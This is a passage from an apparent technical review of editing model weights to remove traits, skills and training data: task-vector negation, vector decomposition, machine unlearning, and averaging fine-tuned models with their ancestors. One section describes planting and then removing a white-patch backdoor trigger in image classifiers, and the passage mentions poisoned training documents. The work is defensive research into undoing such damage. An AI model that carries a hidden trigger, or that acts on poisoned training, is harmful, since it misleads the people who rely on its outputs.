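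The opposite-trait vector is a stricter control than a random vector of the same length. It comes from a fine-tune on similar data without the trait, so it can show how much of an effect comes from the data's format, tone and subject matter, which a random vector lacks. Subtracting the difference between the high-trait and low-trait vectors could also improve the edit itself, because much of what the two vectors have in common would cancel out.

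In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the same school mathematics problems. One was trained by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, and they used the difference between the two models' weights as a "reasoning vector". Subtracting this vector from the official instruction-tuned model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of such problems, from about 45% to 33.4%.

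Zbeeb and colleagues call the effect symmetric, but subtracting the vector lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points, while adding it raised accuracy by only 2.6, or 4.9 when the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. This gap suggests that part of the loss was general damage, since far more changes to a model will spoil its arithmetic than improve it. The result comes from a single run on a single benchmark, which isn't enough to distinguish general damage from removal of the skill.

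Social bias may be harder to subtract than toxicity, according to *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024), which trains a model on biased text and negates the resulting vector. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) extends this kind of subtraction to models that handle images and text. Its formula has two settings, a debiasing intensity and a "blend" with the original model, but they combine into a single strength, λ = intensity × (1 − blend).

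Proxy subtraction often relies on a vector computed from an ancestor model still working after further training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trains a debiasing change on pretrained Llama and Mistral models, then loads the same change into their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models became much less biased, with a minor loss in language modelling and almost none on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. This edit adds a learned correction, so it does not test negation, but it shows that a weight change learned on the ancestor can keep its intended effect in a descendant. The paper also concludes that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify bias, which is too strong because the experiment shows only that instruction tuning left the bias in place.

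### Splitting a vector into shared and unique parts

If the trouble with a behavioural vector is what it has in common with other fine-tunes, one remedy is to find that common part and leave it out of the subtraction. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, do this one layer at a time. For two task vectors, the procedure is:

1. Write the two updates to the layer as matrices W₁ and W₂, and factor each by singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U that go with non-zero singular values span the directions in which the update can shift the layer's output.
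2. Form the projection matrices P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ from those columns. Multiplying by P₁ keeps whatever lies in the directions of the first update and discards the rest.
3. Find the eigenvectors of P₁P₂. A direction that both updates can shift passes through both projections unchanged, so it has eigenvalue 1. A direction that one of the projections wipes out has eigenvalue 0.
4. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 and build a projection P_shared from them. Each eigenvalue is the squared cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions, so this threshold accepts angles of up to about 23 degrees.
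5. Split the first update into a shared part, P_shared W₁, and a unique part, W₁ − P_shared W₁.

Suppose a layer has three outputs. A toxic fine-tune changes outputs 1 and 2, and a fine-tune on physics problems changes outputs 1 and 3. The projections onto these pairs of outputs are diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their product has entries (1, 0, 0), so the two updates share only output 1. A developer would subtract only the toxic update's change to output 2, which is unique to it.

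The method identifies shared directions by their geometry, which need not match their meaning. The projections use U but ignore V, which determines the inputs that trigger the change. If the toxic update alters output 1 in response to insults and the physics update alters it in response to equations, the method still treats output 1 as shared and leaves that part of the toxicity in place. Conversely, a direction that looks unique to toxicity may be one that the pretrained model relies on for grammar and that the other fine-tunes did not change.

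The procedure also assumes that each update can shift only some output directions. This holds for LoRA-style updates, and Damirchi and colleagues trained their toxic vectors with adapters of rank 256. But ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a square weight matrix in every direction. Its projection is then the identity matrix, so the whole toxic update would count as shared and nothing would remain to subtract. Some of the other models in the experiment, including Meta's Llama-2-Chat, were probably fine-tuned this way. The implementation presumably discards weak directions first, although the published steps don't mention it.

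For the toxicity experiment, Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on toxic text from two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, to get two toxic vectors. They compared each vector with other public fine-tunes of the same model, covering subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, and removed whatever it shared with them. They then subtracted the remainder from the pretrained model. The paper gives the number of other fine-tunes as seven in one place but lists ten in another.

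Toxicity fell from 79.1% to 32.1% on ToxiGen and from 51.4% to 5.9% on RealToxicityPrompts. Lower ToxiGen scores are better here, unlike in the results that Hu and colleagues report. Average accuracy on four control tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and question answering fell from 35.9% to 34.2% for one edited model and to 34.7% for the other. Subtracting an undivided toxic vector did worse on every measure, with toxicity of 73.1% on ToxiGen and 17.3% on RealToxicityPrompts, and control accuracy of 31.5%.

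This comparison favours decomposition, but it may not be like for like. Damirchi and colleagues say they took baseline results from the paper on Model Surgery, a competing method that edits selected rows of the weight matrices. If those results include the undivided vector, its training data and strength may also have differed. Model Surgery itself came close, with toxicity of 39.9% and 5.2% and control accuracy of 34.9%.

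As λ increased, control accuracy fell fastest with only two other fine-tunes, both chat models, and most slowly with all the other fine-tunes. Using all of them also gave the best balance between toxicity and control accuracy. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that a larger pool isolates the toxic information more precisely.

That may be right, but a simpler effect could explain part of the pattern. Each additional fine-tune can only remove material from the toxic vector, so a larger pool leaves a shorter vector, which does less damage at the same λ. The vector's length is important because the strengths they tried went as high as about 5. A random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison does not include one. The pools also differed in the kinds of models they contained, since the smallest had only chat models and the larger ones added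 models for specialist subjects.

### Subtracting a robot skill from a model that learned it

The experiments above all subtract a fine-tune's vector from a model that had not gone through that fine-tune. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, an audit from August 2026, comes closer to a rollback because it removes a skill from a model that had learned it together with others. The models are vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The main one controls a simulated arm and had learned ten household tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. For each task, the audit subtracts the vector of a specialist model trained on that task alone, then runs all ten tasks 20 times each.

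The audit counts a target as suppressed if its success rate drops to 20% or less. If the other nine tasks still succeed at least 40% of the time on average, it counts the edit as separating the target from the controls. At λ = 1, the ten skills divided as follows:

- Five separated. Their success rates fell to 15% or less, and the controls kept 58% of their unedited success on average.
- Three resisted. Turning on the stove and putting a bowl on the stove still succeeded every time, and putting a bowl on top of the cabinet succeeded 30% of the time.
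- Two took everything down with them. Subtracting the vector for putting a bowl on a plate, or the one for putting a wine bottle on a rack, left the robot unable to do any of the ten tasks.

Raising λ does not rescue the resistant skills. They gave way only at λ = 1.25 or above, and by 1.5 every task failed.

The five separable skills were then tested again, with λ chosen separately for each skill and starting positions that had not been used to choose it. Control retention in the table is the average success on the nine other tasks after the edit, as a share of their success before it.

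| Skill subtracted | λ | Successes on that skill | Control retention | Worst control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

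The audit takes its title from this contrast. Suppression "sticks" in the sense that it carried over to new starting positions and reworded instructions. The unedited robot obeyed three paraphrases of the middle-drawer instruction at least 80% of the time, and the edited one never did. But the suppression wasn't permanent, because a little retraining quickly restored the drawer skill. Locality, meaning that the edit affects only its target, was much weaker. Every edit badly damaged at least one other task, and four of the five reduced another task's success rate to zero. Measuring only the targets would have missed this damage, because all five were completely suppressed.

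The random-vector control shows that both the direction and the size of the edit matter. In an earlier run with four tasks, subtracting the drawer vector at λ = 1 took the drawer skill from 100% to 0%, while subtracting a random vector of equal size took it only to 75%. On the other three tasks, average success fell 60 points with the drawer vector (from 98% to 38%) and 25 points with the random one (to 73%). Most of the random vector's damage was to a single task, opening the top drawer and putting a bowl inside, which dropped from 95% to 40%. Some skills may be so close to failing that almost any edit would break them.

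A smaller λ helps, as expected if size is part of the problem. At λ = 0.75, the drawer skill was still at 0%, and the same three controls averaged about 75%. But the right λ depends on the specialist. Of three drawer specialists trained with the same settings, one left the drawer skill at 70% when subtracted at λ = 1.

The audit also includes a reference policy retrained without the drawer task. This policy never opened the drawer and succeeded at the other nine tasks 95.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for negation and 93.3% for the unedited policy. Gradient Difference, which trains the model to fail at the target task while continuing to train it on the others, reached 88.3%. It needs data from both the target task and the tasks to keep. Negation needs no data once the specialist exists, but its success rate was about 22 points lower than that of retraining.

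The similarity between skill vectors did not predict which edits would work. The vectors were nearly orthogonal in all four families of tasks that the audit examined, with an average cosine close to 0.01, yet average success on the non-target tasks ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. Outside the household family, no edit cleanly separated a target from its controls. Subtracting several skills at once was worse. Removing two of the separable skills together left success on the controls at 10%, and removing three left the robot unable to do anything.

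### From robot skills to language-model traits

One edit in the audit wrecked the robot's policy but raised its error on recorded demonstrations less than a successful, selective edit did. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so small errors can build up, as they can when a language model writes a long reply. Error on recorded demonstrations doesn't capture this build-up, and perplexity probably doesn't either, because it scores a model on text that someone else wrote. A small change in perplexity, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, is therefore weak evidence that long replies are unharmed.

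It is harder to say whether language models would suffer as much collateral damage. A robot trial either succeeds or fails, so one slip can turn a nearly correct movement into a failure, while a slightly worse reply may still be useful. The same amount of damage could therefore look worse in a robot than in a language model. But each robot skill has its own instruction and its own specialist model trained on clean examples, which a trait such as flattery lacks. Robot skills are therefore the easier case, and if subtracting one often damages others, there is little reason to expect better results with flattery.

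Removing a skill also differs from removing a trait. An edit that removes a skill only has to make the robot fail, and the success rate does not distinguish a robot that leaves the drawer alone from one that knocks the bowl off the table. A language model that stops flattering people still has to answer them, so a test of the edit has to check how it answers instead.

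## Experiments that subtract specific training data

Fine-tuning data often mixes useful examples with bad ones, such as wrong labels, private records or deliberately poisoned documents. Removing the influence of the bad examples after training is the strictest test of selective rollback. The model learned both kinds together, so the edit has to separate their effects. The experimenter also knows which examples were bad and can retrain a model without them as a reference, which allows a more exact comparison than is possible for a trait such as extraversion.

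Research on this problem is called machine unlearning. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest are the retain set.

### Correcting a model trained on wrong labels

Mozafari and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers, not language models. They set aside 2% of the training images, corrupted a chosen share of the rest, and trained until the model fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. They then corrupted the set-aside images and trained the model on them briefly to get the proxy vector. When the wrong labels were random, they made two proxy vectors from the same images, each with different wrong labels, and subtracted the average of the two.

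Choosing the strength λ is harder for wrong labels than for a backdoor, where one can count how often the trigger still works. The model has memorised mistakes about particular training images, and the proxy images were not among them. Mozafari and colleagues therefore choose λ using the model's internal features, which requires no correct labels. For each λ between 0.05 and 4, they find each proxy image's nearest neighbours in feature space and measure how often the model gives neighbours the same label. Training on wrong labels blurs the boundaries between classes, so this agreement should rise as the corruption fades. The score also includes a penalty for predicting too few classes, because a model that gave every image the same label would otherwise get a perfect score.

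The table gives test accuracy for classifiers built on CLIP. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Systematic errors always replace a class's correct label with the same wrong one. The clean-label column shows the result of training the corrupted model on the set-aside images with their correct labels instead.

| Training data | Corrupted model | Minus random vector | Minus proxy vector | Trained on clean labels | Retrained reference |
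|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | 51.9% | 52.0% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic errors | 83.1% | 83.1% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random errors | 72.5% | 72.4% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random errors | 24.9% | 24.7% | 64.9% | 74.3% | 86.9% |

The random vector had almost no effect, so the proxy's direction must account for the improvement. Subtracting the proxy closed 86% of the gap to the reference in the first row and 65% in the last. The average over all the CLIP experiments with wrong labels was 69%, higher than for training on clean labels.

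That average makes the proxy method look better than it is, because small gaps count as much as large ones. On CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, the corrupted model was only two points below the reference. Training on clean labels lowered it by another 1.1 points, which counts in the average as a recovery of −55%. With 80% wrong labels, clean labels beat the proxy by about nine points on both CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The proxy's real advantage is that wrong labels take almost no effort to make.

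Pretraining made a large difference. Average recovery was 27% for networks that started from random weights, 29% for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and 74% for DINOv3, a much more extensively pretrained image model. These averages are only roughly comparable because they cover different mixtures of datasets and error rates, but they give some reason to expect better results from language models, which are also extensively pretrained, than from small networks.

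The method also modestly improved accuracy on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real label errors, from 66.4% to 69.3%. Accuracy with clean labels was 71.6%. The proxy used random errors, which probably don't match the real ones, so even a rough proxy can be useful.

### Removing a backdoor

To create a backdoor, Mozafari and colleagues added a white patch to the corner of some training images and gave those images all the same label. The corrupted CLIP models then predicted that label for every image with the patch. Subtracting a proxy vector reduced the rate to about 2% or less. Training on clean images left it at 100%, presumably because images without the patch don't change how the model responds to the patch.

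The damage to ordinary accuracy varied widely. With DINOv3 and 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on CIFAR-10 but from 89.0% to 72.8% on CIFAR-100. The rule for choosing λ depends only on whether the trigger still works, so it doesn't detect such a loss. The proxy images also carry the real trigger, so a developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could not make them.

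Average accuracy may also miss some of the damage. As λ increased, the model changed its answers on training images whose labels had never been corrupted. Many of the first images affected were ambiguous or probably mislabelled in the original dataset, but others were unusual examples of their class. A language model might likewise lose correct but rare knowledge first.

### What the proxy vector points towards

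Mozafari and colleagues also compared the proxy vector with the weight change from training on clean labels. The cosine similarity between the two was about −0.1 for random errors and as low as −0.45 for systematic ones. A negative cosine means that subtracting the proxy moves the weights partly in the direction of clean training. The cosine was close to zero for backdoors, which fits the finding that clean training doesn't remove backdoors.

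The proxy vector was also nearly orthogonal to τ, the update from the original training run. This is hard to reconcile with the method's premise that τ is the sum of a clean part and a corruption part, and that the proxy estimates the corruption part. If the corruption part were large and the proxy pointed along it, the proxy should overlap with τ, unless the clean and corruption parts strongly opposed each other. More likely, subtracting the proxy counteracts the corruption along a different direction from the one in which training introduced it.

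If the two vectors are exactly orthogonal, the edited model's squared distance from the ancestor is

‖θ₁ − λτₚ − θ₀‖² = ‖τ‖² + λ²‖τₚ‖²

which is larger than before the edit. The model behaves more like one that never saw the corruption, but its weights have moved slightly further from where training began.

### Splitting the update into retain and forget parts

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, start from the original update instead of a new fine-tune. They write

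τ_R = τ − τ_F

where τ_F is the forget part, which the method has to find, and τ_R is the retain part. They do not assume that separate fine-tunes on the two sets would add up to τ. The retain part is simply what remains after the subtraction, and the aim is to choose τ_F so that this remainder behaves like an update learned from the retain set alone.

The method relies on the fact that gradient descent on the forget examples can only change a linear layer along the directions of those examples' inputs to the layer. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, and the gradient from one example is a column vector times xᵀ, so every row of the resulting change is a multiple of x. For instance, if the third entry of x was always zero for the forget examples, they could not have changed the third column of the matrix. The inputs shift as earlier layers train, so inputs recorded after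 training only approximate these directions.

For each layer, Tang and colleagues do the following:

1. Run both sets of examples through the fine-tuned model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Find the k main directions of the forget inputs, and make them the columns of a matrix Q_F. Build Q_R from the retain inputs in the same way.
3. Write the forget part as τ_F = BQ_Fᵀ, which restricts it to the forget directions and leaves only the small matrix B to choose.
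4. Choose B to make the sum ‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + μ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖² small, where P_F = Q_FQ_Fᵀ and P_R = Q_RQ_Rᵀ project onto the two sets of directions.
5. Subtract λτ_F from the layer's weights.

The first term makes the forget part capture as much as possible of the update's effect on forget inputs. The second penalises any effect on retain inputs, and the third keeps the edit small. At the exact minimum, the forget part contains a fraction 1/(1 + γ + μσ²) of the update along each forget direction, where σ measures that direction's overlap with the retain directions. With γ = 0.25 and μ = 5, the fraction is 80% for a direction with no overlap (σ = 0) and 16% for one with full overlap (σ = 1).

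Tang and colleagues tested this mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by removing groups of related classes such as five kinds of tree. The table shows results averaged over three groups from CIFAR-100, for models that started from pretrained weights. The test images include the forgotten classes, so even the reference model misclassifies those.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | All test images |
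|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Plain negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| Retain and forget split | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% |

Plain negation of a vector obtained by fine-tuning on the forget set lowered test accuracy by nearly eight points relative to the reference. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop to overlap with directions used for the retain set. Plain negation can also fail to remove much of the forget set. When they used it to remove ten classes of insects and similar animals from a model trained from scratch on another dataset, the model still recognised 23% of the forget images.

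NegMerge combines several negation vectors and keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them. It did little better than plain negation in the table and slightly worse on the insects, at 26%. If all the vectors contain the same unwanted overlap, this filter will not remove it.

The split worked best in the later layers. Leaving the first 35 to 40 convolutional layers unchanged improved accuracy on the retain and test images by two to five points. Early layers detect edges and textures, which trees share with other objects, while later ones represent more specific objects. Removing a language model's habit of using a certain phrase might require edits at a different depth.

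### How close the remainder comes to retraining

Tang and colleagues measured the difference between τ_R and the retrained reference's update, relative to the size of the reference's update. For the tree classes, this relative error was 0.751 before the edit and between 0.750 and 0.754 after it, so by this measure the subtraction brought the weights no closer to the reference. Two independent retraining runs differed from each other by 0.72 to 0.73. With this much variation between runs, distance in weight space hardly shows whether a model has forgotten anything.

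The model's predictions are a better guide. On the forget images, the divergence between the edited model's predicted probabilities and the reference's was 5.3 for the best version of the split and between 5.9 and 6.6 for rival methods. Identical predictions would give a divergence of zero, so even the best version was still far from matching the reference.

In a harder version of the test, Tang and colleagues put half of the images of each kind of tree in the forget set and kept the other half. The reference model, trained from scratch on the remaining data, recognised 99.9% of the kept tree images, 70.6% of the forgotten ones and 66.4% of new ones. The edited model recognised about 72% of each half and only 45.8% of new tree images, so it had become worse at recognising trees in general. It still scored 0.97 on a summary measure where 1 means a perfect match with the reference, because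 the kept tree images made up only 2.6% of the retain set.

When the forget set was a random sample from all 100 classes, the edit had almost no effect. The edited model still recognised 99.6% of the forgotten images, compared with 74.9% for the reference model. The method relies on what the forget examples have in common, and randomly chosen images share nothing that distinguishes them from the rest.

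Tang and colleagues propose a score for how separable a forget set is, which can be computed before any edit. It was 0.17 for whole tree classes and 0.07 for the random sample, but also 0.17 for the half-classes. A low score can indicate that the forget set has nothing distinctive for an edit to remove, but the score did not predict that the edit would damage wanted examples of the same kind. The same problem seems likely in a language model fine-tuned on a mix of sound and dangerous medical advice. Subtracting what the dangerous examples share could easily make the model worse at medicine.

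### Negation in language-model unlearning

Gradient ascent, which ruined GPT-2's writing in the toxicity experiment, has an objective with no lower limit, so training can keep changing the weights until the model is useless. Negation avoids this problem by first training the model to assign the unwanted text a higher probability, which has a natural end point. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, prove for logistic regression that the fine-tuning that produces a task vector converges but gradient ascent does not.

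Tang and colleagues tested their split on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The ancestor is the public instruction-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model was trained on 4,000 question–answer pairs. The task is to forget the 400 pairs about 20 of the authors. This is an unusually direct test of rollback for a language model because the result can be compared with a public reference model trained only on the other 3,600 pairs.

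The ordinary version of the split failed. The forget and retain directions overlapped by about 0.9, and the model forgot both sets of authors at the same rate. To protect retained knowledge, Tang and colleagues then removed the 1,024 main retain directions from the forget inputs in each layer before building the forget part.

The table compares the corrected split with RMU, an established unlearning method that needs further training. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference from the reference, so a value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Utility combines scores on questions the model should still answer.

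| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Probability of forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.650 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Corrected split | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.20 |

The corrected split and RMU did about equally well. The split left the forgotten answers somewhat more likely than in the reference model, while RMU made them less likely, which could reveal that someone had removed them. The p-value of 0.131 means that this test did not detect a difference between the edited model and the reference, which doesn't establish that they match.

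The result is preliminary because it comes from one model, one forget set and one run, and because Tang and colleagues used the reference to tune their own method but ran RMU at its default settings. The edit also needed λ = 64, since the protected directions had contained most of the update and the method had to magnify what was left. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit this strong extrapolates along directions private to the forget set and does not remove a piece of the fine-tuning. As with the proxy vectors for image classifiers, the behaviour moved towards the reference, but the weights did not go back along the path they took in training.

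### Damage from repeated subtraction

Requests to remove data often arrive one after another. Wuerkaixi and colleagues subtract each new vector from the latest model, so the model after request t is

θᵗ = θᵗ⁻¹ − λ(θ_ftᵗ − θᵗ⁻¹)

where θ_ftᵗ is the latest model after fine-tuning on the new forget set. They describe two ways in which the damage can grow. In accumulative decline, each subtraction does some harm and the harm adds up. In cascading degradation, earlier subtractions partly erase the next forget set before its turn comes, and a full-strength edit then removes too much.

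In one demonstration of cascading degradation, a model had to forget five groups of TOFU questions in turn. Later groups became less likely before the model was asked to forget them. For a similar amount of forgetting, each request also reduced utility more than it would have on the original model. The demonstration used a milder form of gradient ascent, but negation could have the same problem. Fine-tuning pushes harder on words to which the model assigns a low probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. Half-forgotten text may therefore produce a larger vector to subtract than text that the model predicts well.

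Wuerkaixi and colleagues make three changes to the fine-tuning that produces the vector:

- To prevent excessive removal, they multiply the loss on each word by σ(s(p − 1)), where p is the word's probability before the fine-tune. With s = 5, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 0.38 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.1, so the fine-tune largely ignores words that the model has already forgotten.
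- To keep damage from piling up in the same weights, they learn a mask that confines each request to a small set of weights and encourages different requests to use different ones.
- To protect weights that earlier requests have already changed, they give those weights a lower learning rate.

The model reportedly kept over 95% of its utility after a series of unlearning requests, while some rival unlearning methods destroyed the model's utility completely. The comparison did not include a model retrained after each request.

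### When forgotten material returns

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, avoid building on a damaged model by returning to the ancestor for every request. They work with CLIP, and the ancestor is the pretrained model. For each new request, their algorithm does the following:

1. Fine-tune the ancestor on the new forget set and compute the task vector.
2. Keep the 30% of its entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
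3. Store this masked vector with those from all earlier requests.
4. For each weight, add up the stored entries. The sign of the sum becomes the dominant direction for that weight.
5. Average only the non-zero entries that have the dominant sign, and discard the others.
6. Subtract 0.7 times the resulting vector from the ancestor.

Suppose three requests have entries of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5 for the same weight. Their sum is positive, so the algorithm discards −0.5 and averages the other two to get 0.45. A plain average of all three would be 0.13, which would weaken the first two removals. The merged entry has the opposite sign to the third request's entry, so the third removal has to depend on other weights.

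Lin and colleagues made a small CLIP model forget five ImageNet classes, one after another, and compared this rule with plain averaging. The table shows results for the first of these classes and for the classes the model should keep.

| Requests so far | First class, plain average | Kept classes, plain average | First class, sign rule | Kept classes, sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 59.4% | 64% | 59.4% |
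| 1 | 0% | 55.8% | 0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 56.9% | 0% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 57.3% | 0% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 16% | 57.8% | 0% | 54.3% |

With plain averaging, accuracy on the first class had returned to 16% by the fifth request. Lin and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the vectors, but dilution may explain much of the result. Averaging five vectors subtracts only a fifth as much of each one as the first edit did. The model therefore moves back towards the unedited model, which would also explain why accuracy on the kept classes rose. Accuracy on the fifth class, which had only just been added to the average, was still 34%. The sign rule avoids dilution because it divides only by the number of entries that agree. Testing a plain sum would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparison does not include one.

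The two rules probably differ in more than how they average. After one request there is nothing to average, so they should give the same model, but their accuracy on the kept classes already differed slightly. This suggests that the plain average used unmasked vectors.

The sign rule was also imperfect. In a larger CLIP model, it reduced accuracy on the fourth class from 52% to 0%, but that accuracy rose to 8% after the fifth request. The 8% is probably four images, since all of these class accuracies are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test images per class. Accuracy on the kept classes fell only from 71.7% to 70.2% under the sign rule, but fell to 6.0% under gradient ascent applied to the latest model each time.

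Returning to the ancestor therefore limited accumulated damage in these experiments, but it requires the developer to store a vector for every request. This is a drawback when the forget set is private, because adding one of those vectors to the ancestor at full strength partly rebuilds a model that learned the private data.

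## Experiments that average a fine-tuned model with its ancestor

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its ancestor doesn't require a vector for the unwanted trait. Researchers have mostly used it to restore abilities the model lost in fine-tuning while keeping what it learned.

### Image classifiers that became less robust

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and averaged the new weights with those of the pretrained model, its ancestor. The ancestor could already classify images without further training, by finding the class name whose caption best matched each image. Most of the experiments used a large CLIP model, but the trends were similar for ALIGN and BASIC, which also learned from captioned images, and for an image transformer pretrained on JFT, a large image collection.

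Even fine-tuning only the final layer lowered CLIP's average accuracy on five test sets related to ImageNet from 73.3% to 71.8%, while raising its accuracy on ImageNet itself from 76.2% to 85.4%, according to the original CLIP paper. Of the five, accuracy rose only on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. It fell on sketches, artistic renditions, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

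When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers and then averaged the result with the original model, accuracy on the five related test sets was four to six points higher than with earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.6 points. They also tried α = 0.5 on six other test sets.

| Test set | How it differs from the training images | Gain over the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS-FMoW | Satellite images, different geography | 3.5 points |
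| WILDS-iWildCam | Wildlife photographs, different geography | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-10.1 | New images collected to match CIFAR-10 | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | New images collected to match CIFAR-10 | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Small changes over time in a video | 9.0 points |
| YTBB-Robust | Small changes over time in a video | 23.2 points |

Accuracy on the original tasks fell by at most 0.3 points and often rose. These gains are measured against the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much of the original damage averaging repaired.

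Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also report the ancestor's scores. They fine-tuned a large pretrained CLIP-style model to recognise 200 bird species, then tested it on 348 bird classes that were not in the training data. They averaged the fine-tuned model with its ancestor to test whether the damage from fine-tuning was reversible.

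| Share α of the fine-tuned model | The 200 trained species | The 348 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained ancestor) | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| 0.25 | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 91.1% | 71.6% |

Fine-tuning gained about two points on the trained species and lost more than eleven on the other birds. Moving the weights a quarter of the way back to the ancestor's recovered 57% of that loss, and moving them halfway back recovered 94% while keeping the full gain. This is the threshold pattern from the theory of interpolation, because on the path from the ancestor to the fine-tuned model, the gain was complete by the midpoint and most of the loss came after it.

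A second run, whose training captions also described each bird's appearance, gave a similar result. Accuracy on the other birds rose from 76.0% to 82.0% at α = 0.5, compared with 83.0% for the ancestor. Each result comes from a single run with the same model and bird dataset, so the probe shows that this kind of damage can be reversible but not how often it is. Onda and colleagues could not average the models from two other training methods because those methods add special tokens and gates to the network, and the ancestor has no corresponding weights.

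Image classification is an easy case for averaging because both endpoints perform the same task. The pretrained model already recognised 89% of the trained species, so returning to it fully would have lowered accuracy on them by only about two points. Both models also choose from the same list of labels, and when they disagree, one of them may well be right. The feature-overlap model predicts that averaging helps most in this situation.

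Results are often harder to judge for language models, because the fine-tuned model and its ancestor may reply differently to the same request, and there is no correct label to show which reply is better.

### Abilities lost in preference training

Lin and colleagues, who proposed the feature-overlap model, tested averaging on a language model after RLHF. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small pretrained model, on chatbot conversations to get an instruction-tuned ancestor. They then applied RLHF to this ancestor, using data about which answers people find helpful and harmless.

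The main experiments used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model, a separate network that predicts human preferences, scores them. The model then trains on the highest-scoring answers, and the cycle repeats.

As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and translating French into English. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this decline in ability the alignment tax.

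Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other ways to reduce the tax:

- stopping RLHF early
- penalising the distance between the model's weights and the ancestor's
- training only a LoRA update
- penalising differences between the model's outputs and the ancestor's
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it protects the old abilities. Varying that setting traces a curve of reward against ability, and a better method keeps more of the old abilities at the same reward. Averaging had a better curve than nearly all the other methods. According to the abstract, it was the best of all the methods compared, but the description of the results supports only "nearly all".

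All of these methods, including averaging, lowered the reward as the old abilities came back, though averaging gave a better trade-off than the others. A single reward score also doesn't show which part of the preference training weakened. The training data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who averages to recover translation ability could unknowingly make the model less harmless. The ToxiGen scores that Hu and colleagues report make this a realistic worry, although their ancestor was a pretrained model, not an instruction-tuned one.

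Mixing some of the old training data into the new training, known as replay, is a common remedy for forgetting. Developers often can't use it because the pretraining data are private, but OpenLLaMA's are public, so Lin and colleagues could test it. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as there was RLHF data, and replay still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They attribute this to the replayed sample covering only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. That seems plausible, since the ancestor's weights reflect all of its pretraining, so averaging can draw on abilities that a small sample of text doesn't exercise.

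Averaging did better than early stopping in these experiments, so the two are not equivalent, although Mozafari and colleagues describe interpolation as early stopping applied after training. Wortsman and colleagues likewise found that averaging improved on the checkpoints saved during training. Some models on the straight line between the fine-tuned model and its ancestor are therefore better than any that training passed through.

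### Separate ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues found one exception to this trade-off. When they averaged only the layers nearest the input and kept the RLHF weights in the rest, both the reward and the scores on other tasks improved. Averaging other layers gave quite different trade-offs.

They therefore propose dividing the network into K groups of layers and giving each group its own share αᵢ of the fine-tuned model. The weights in group i become

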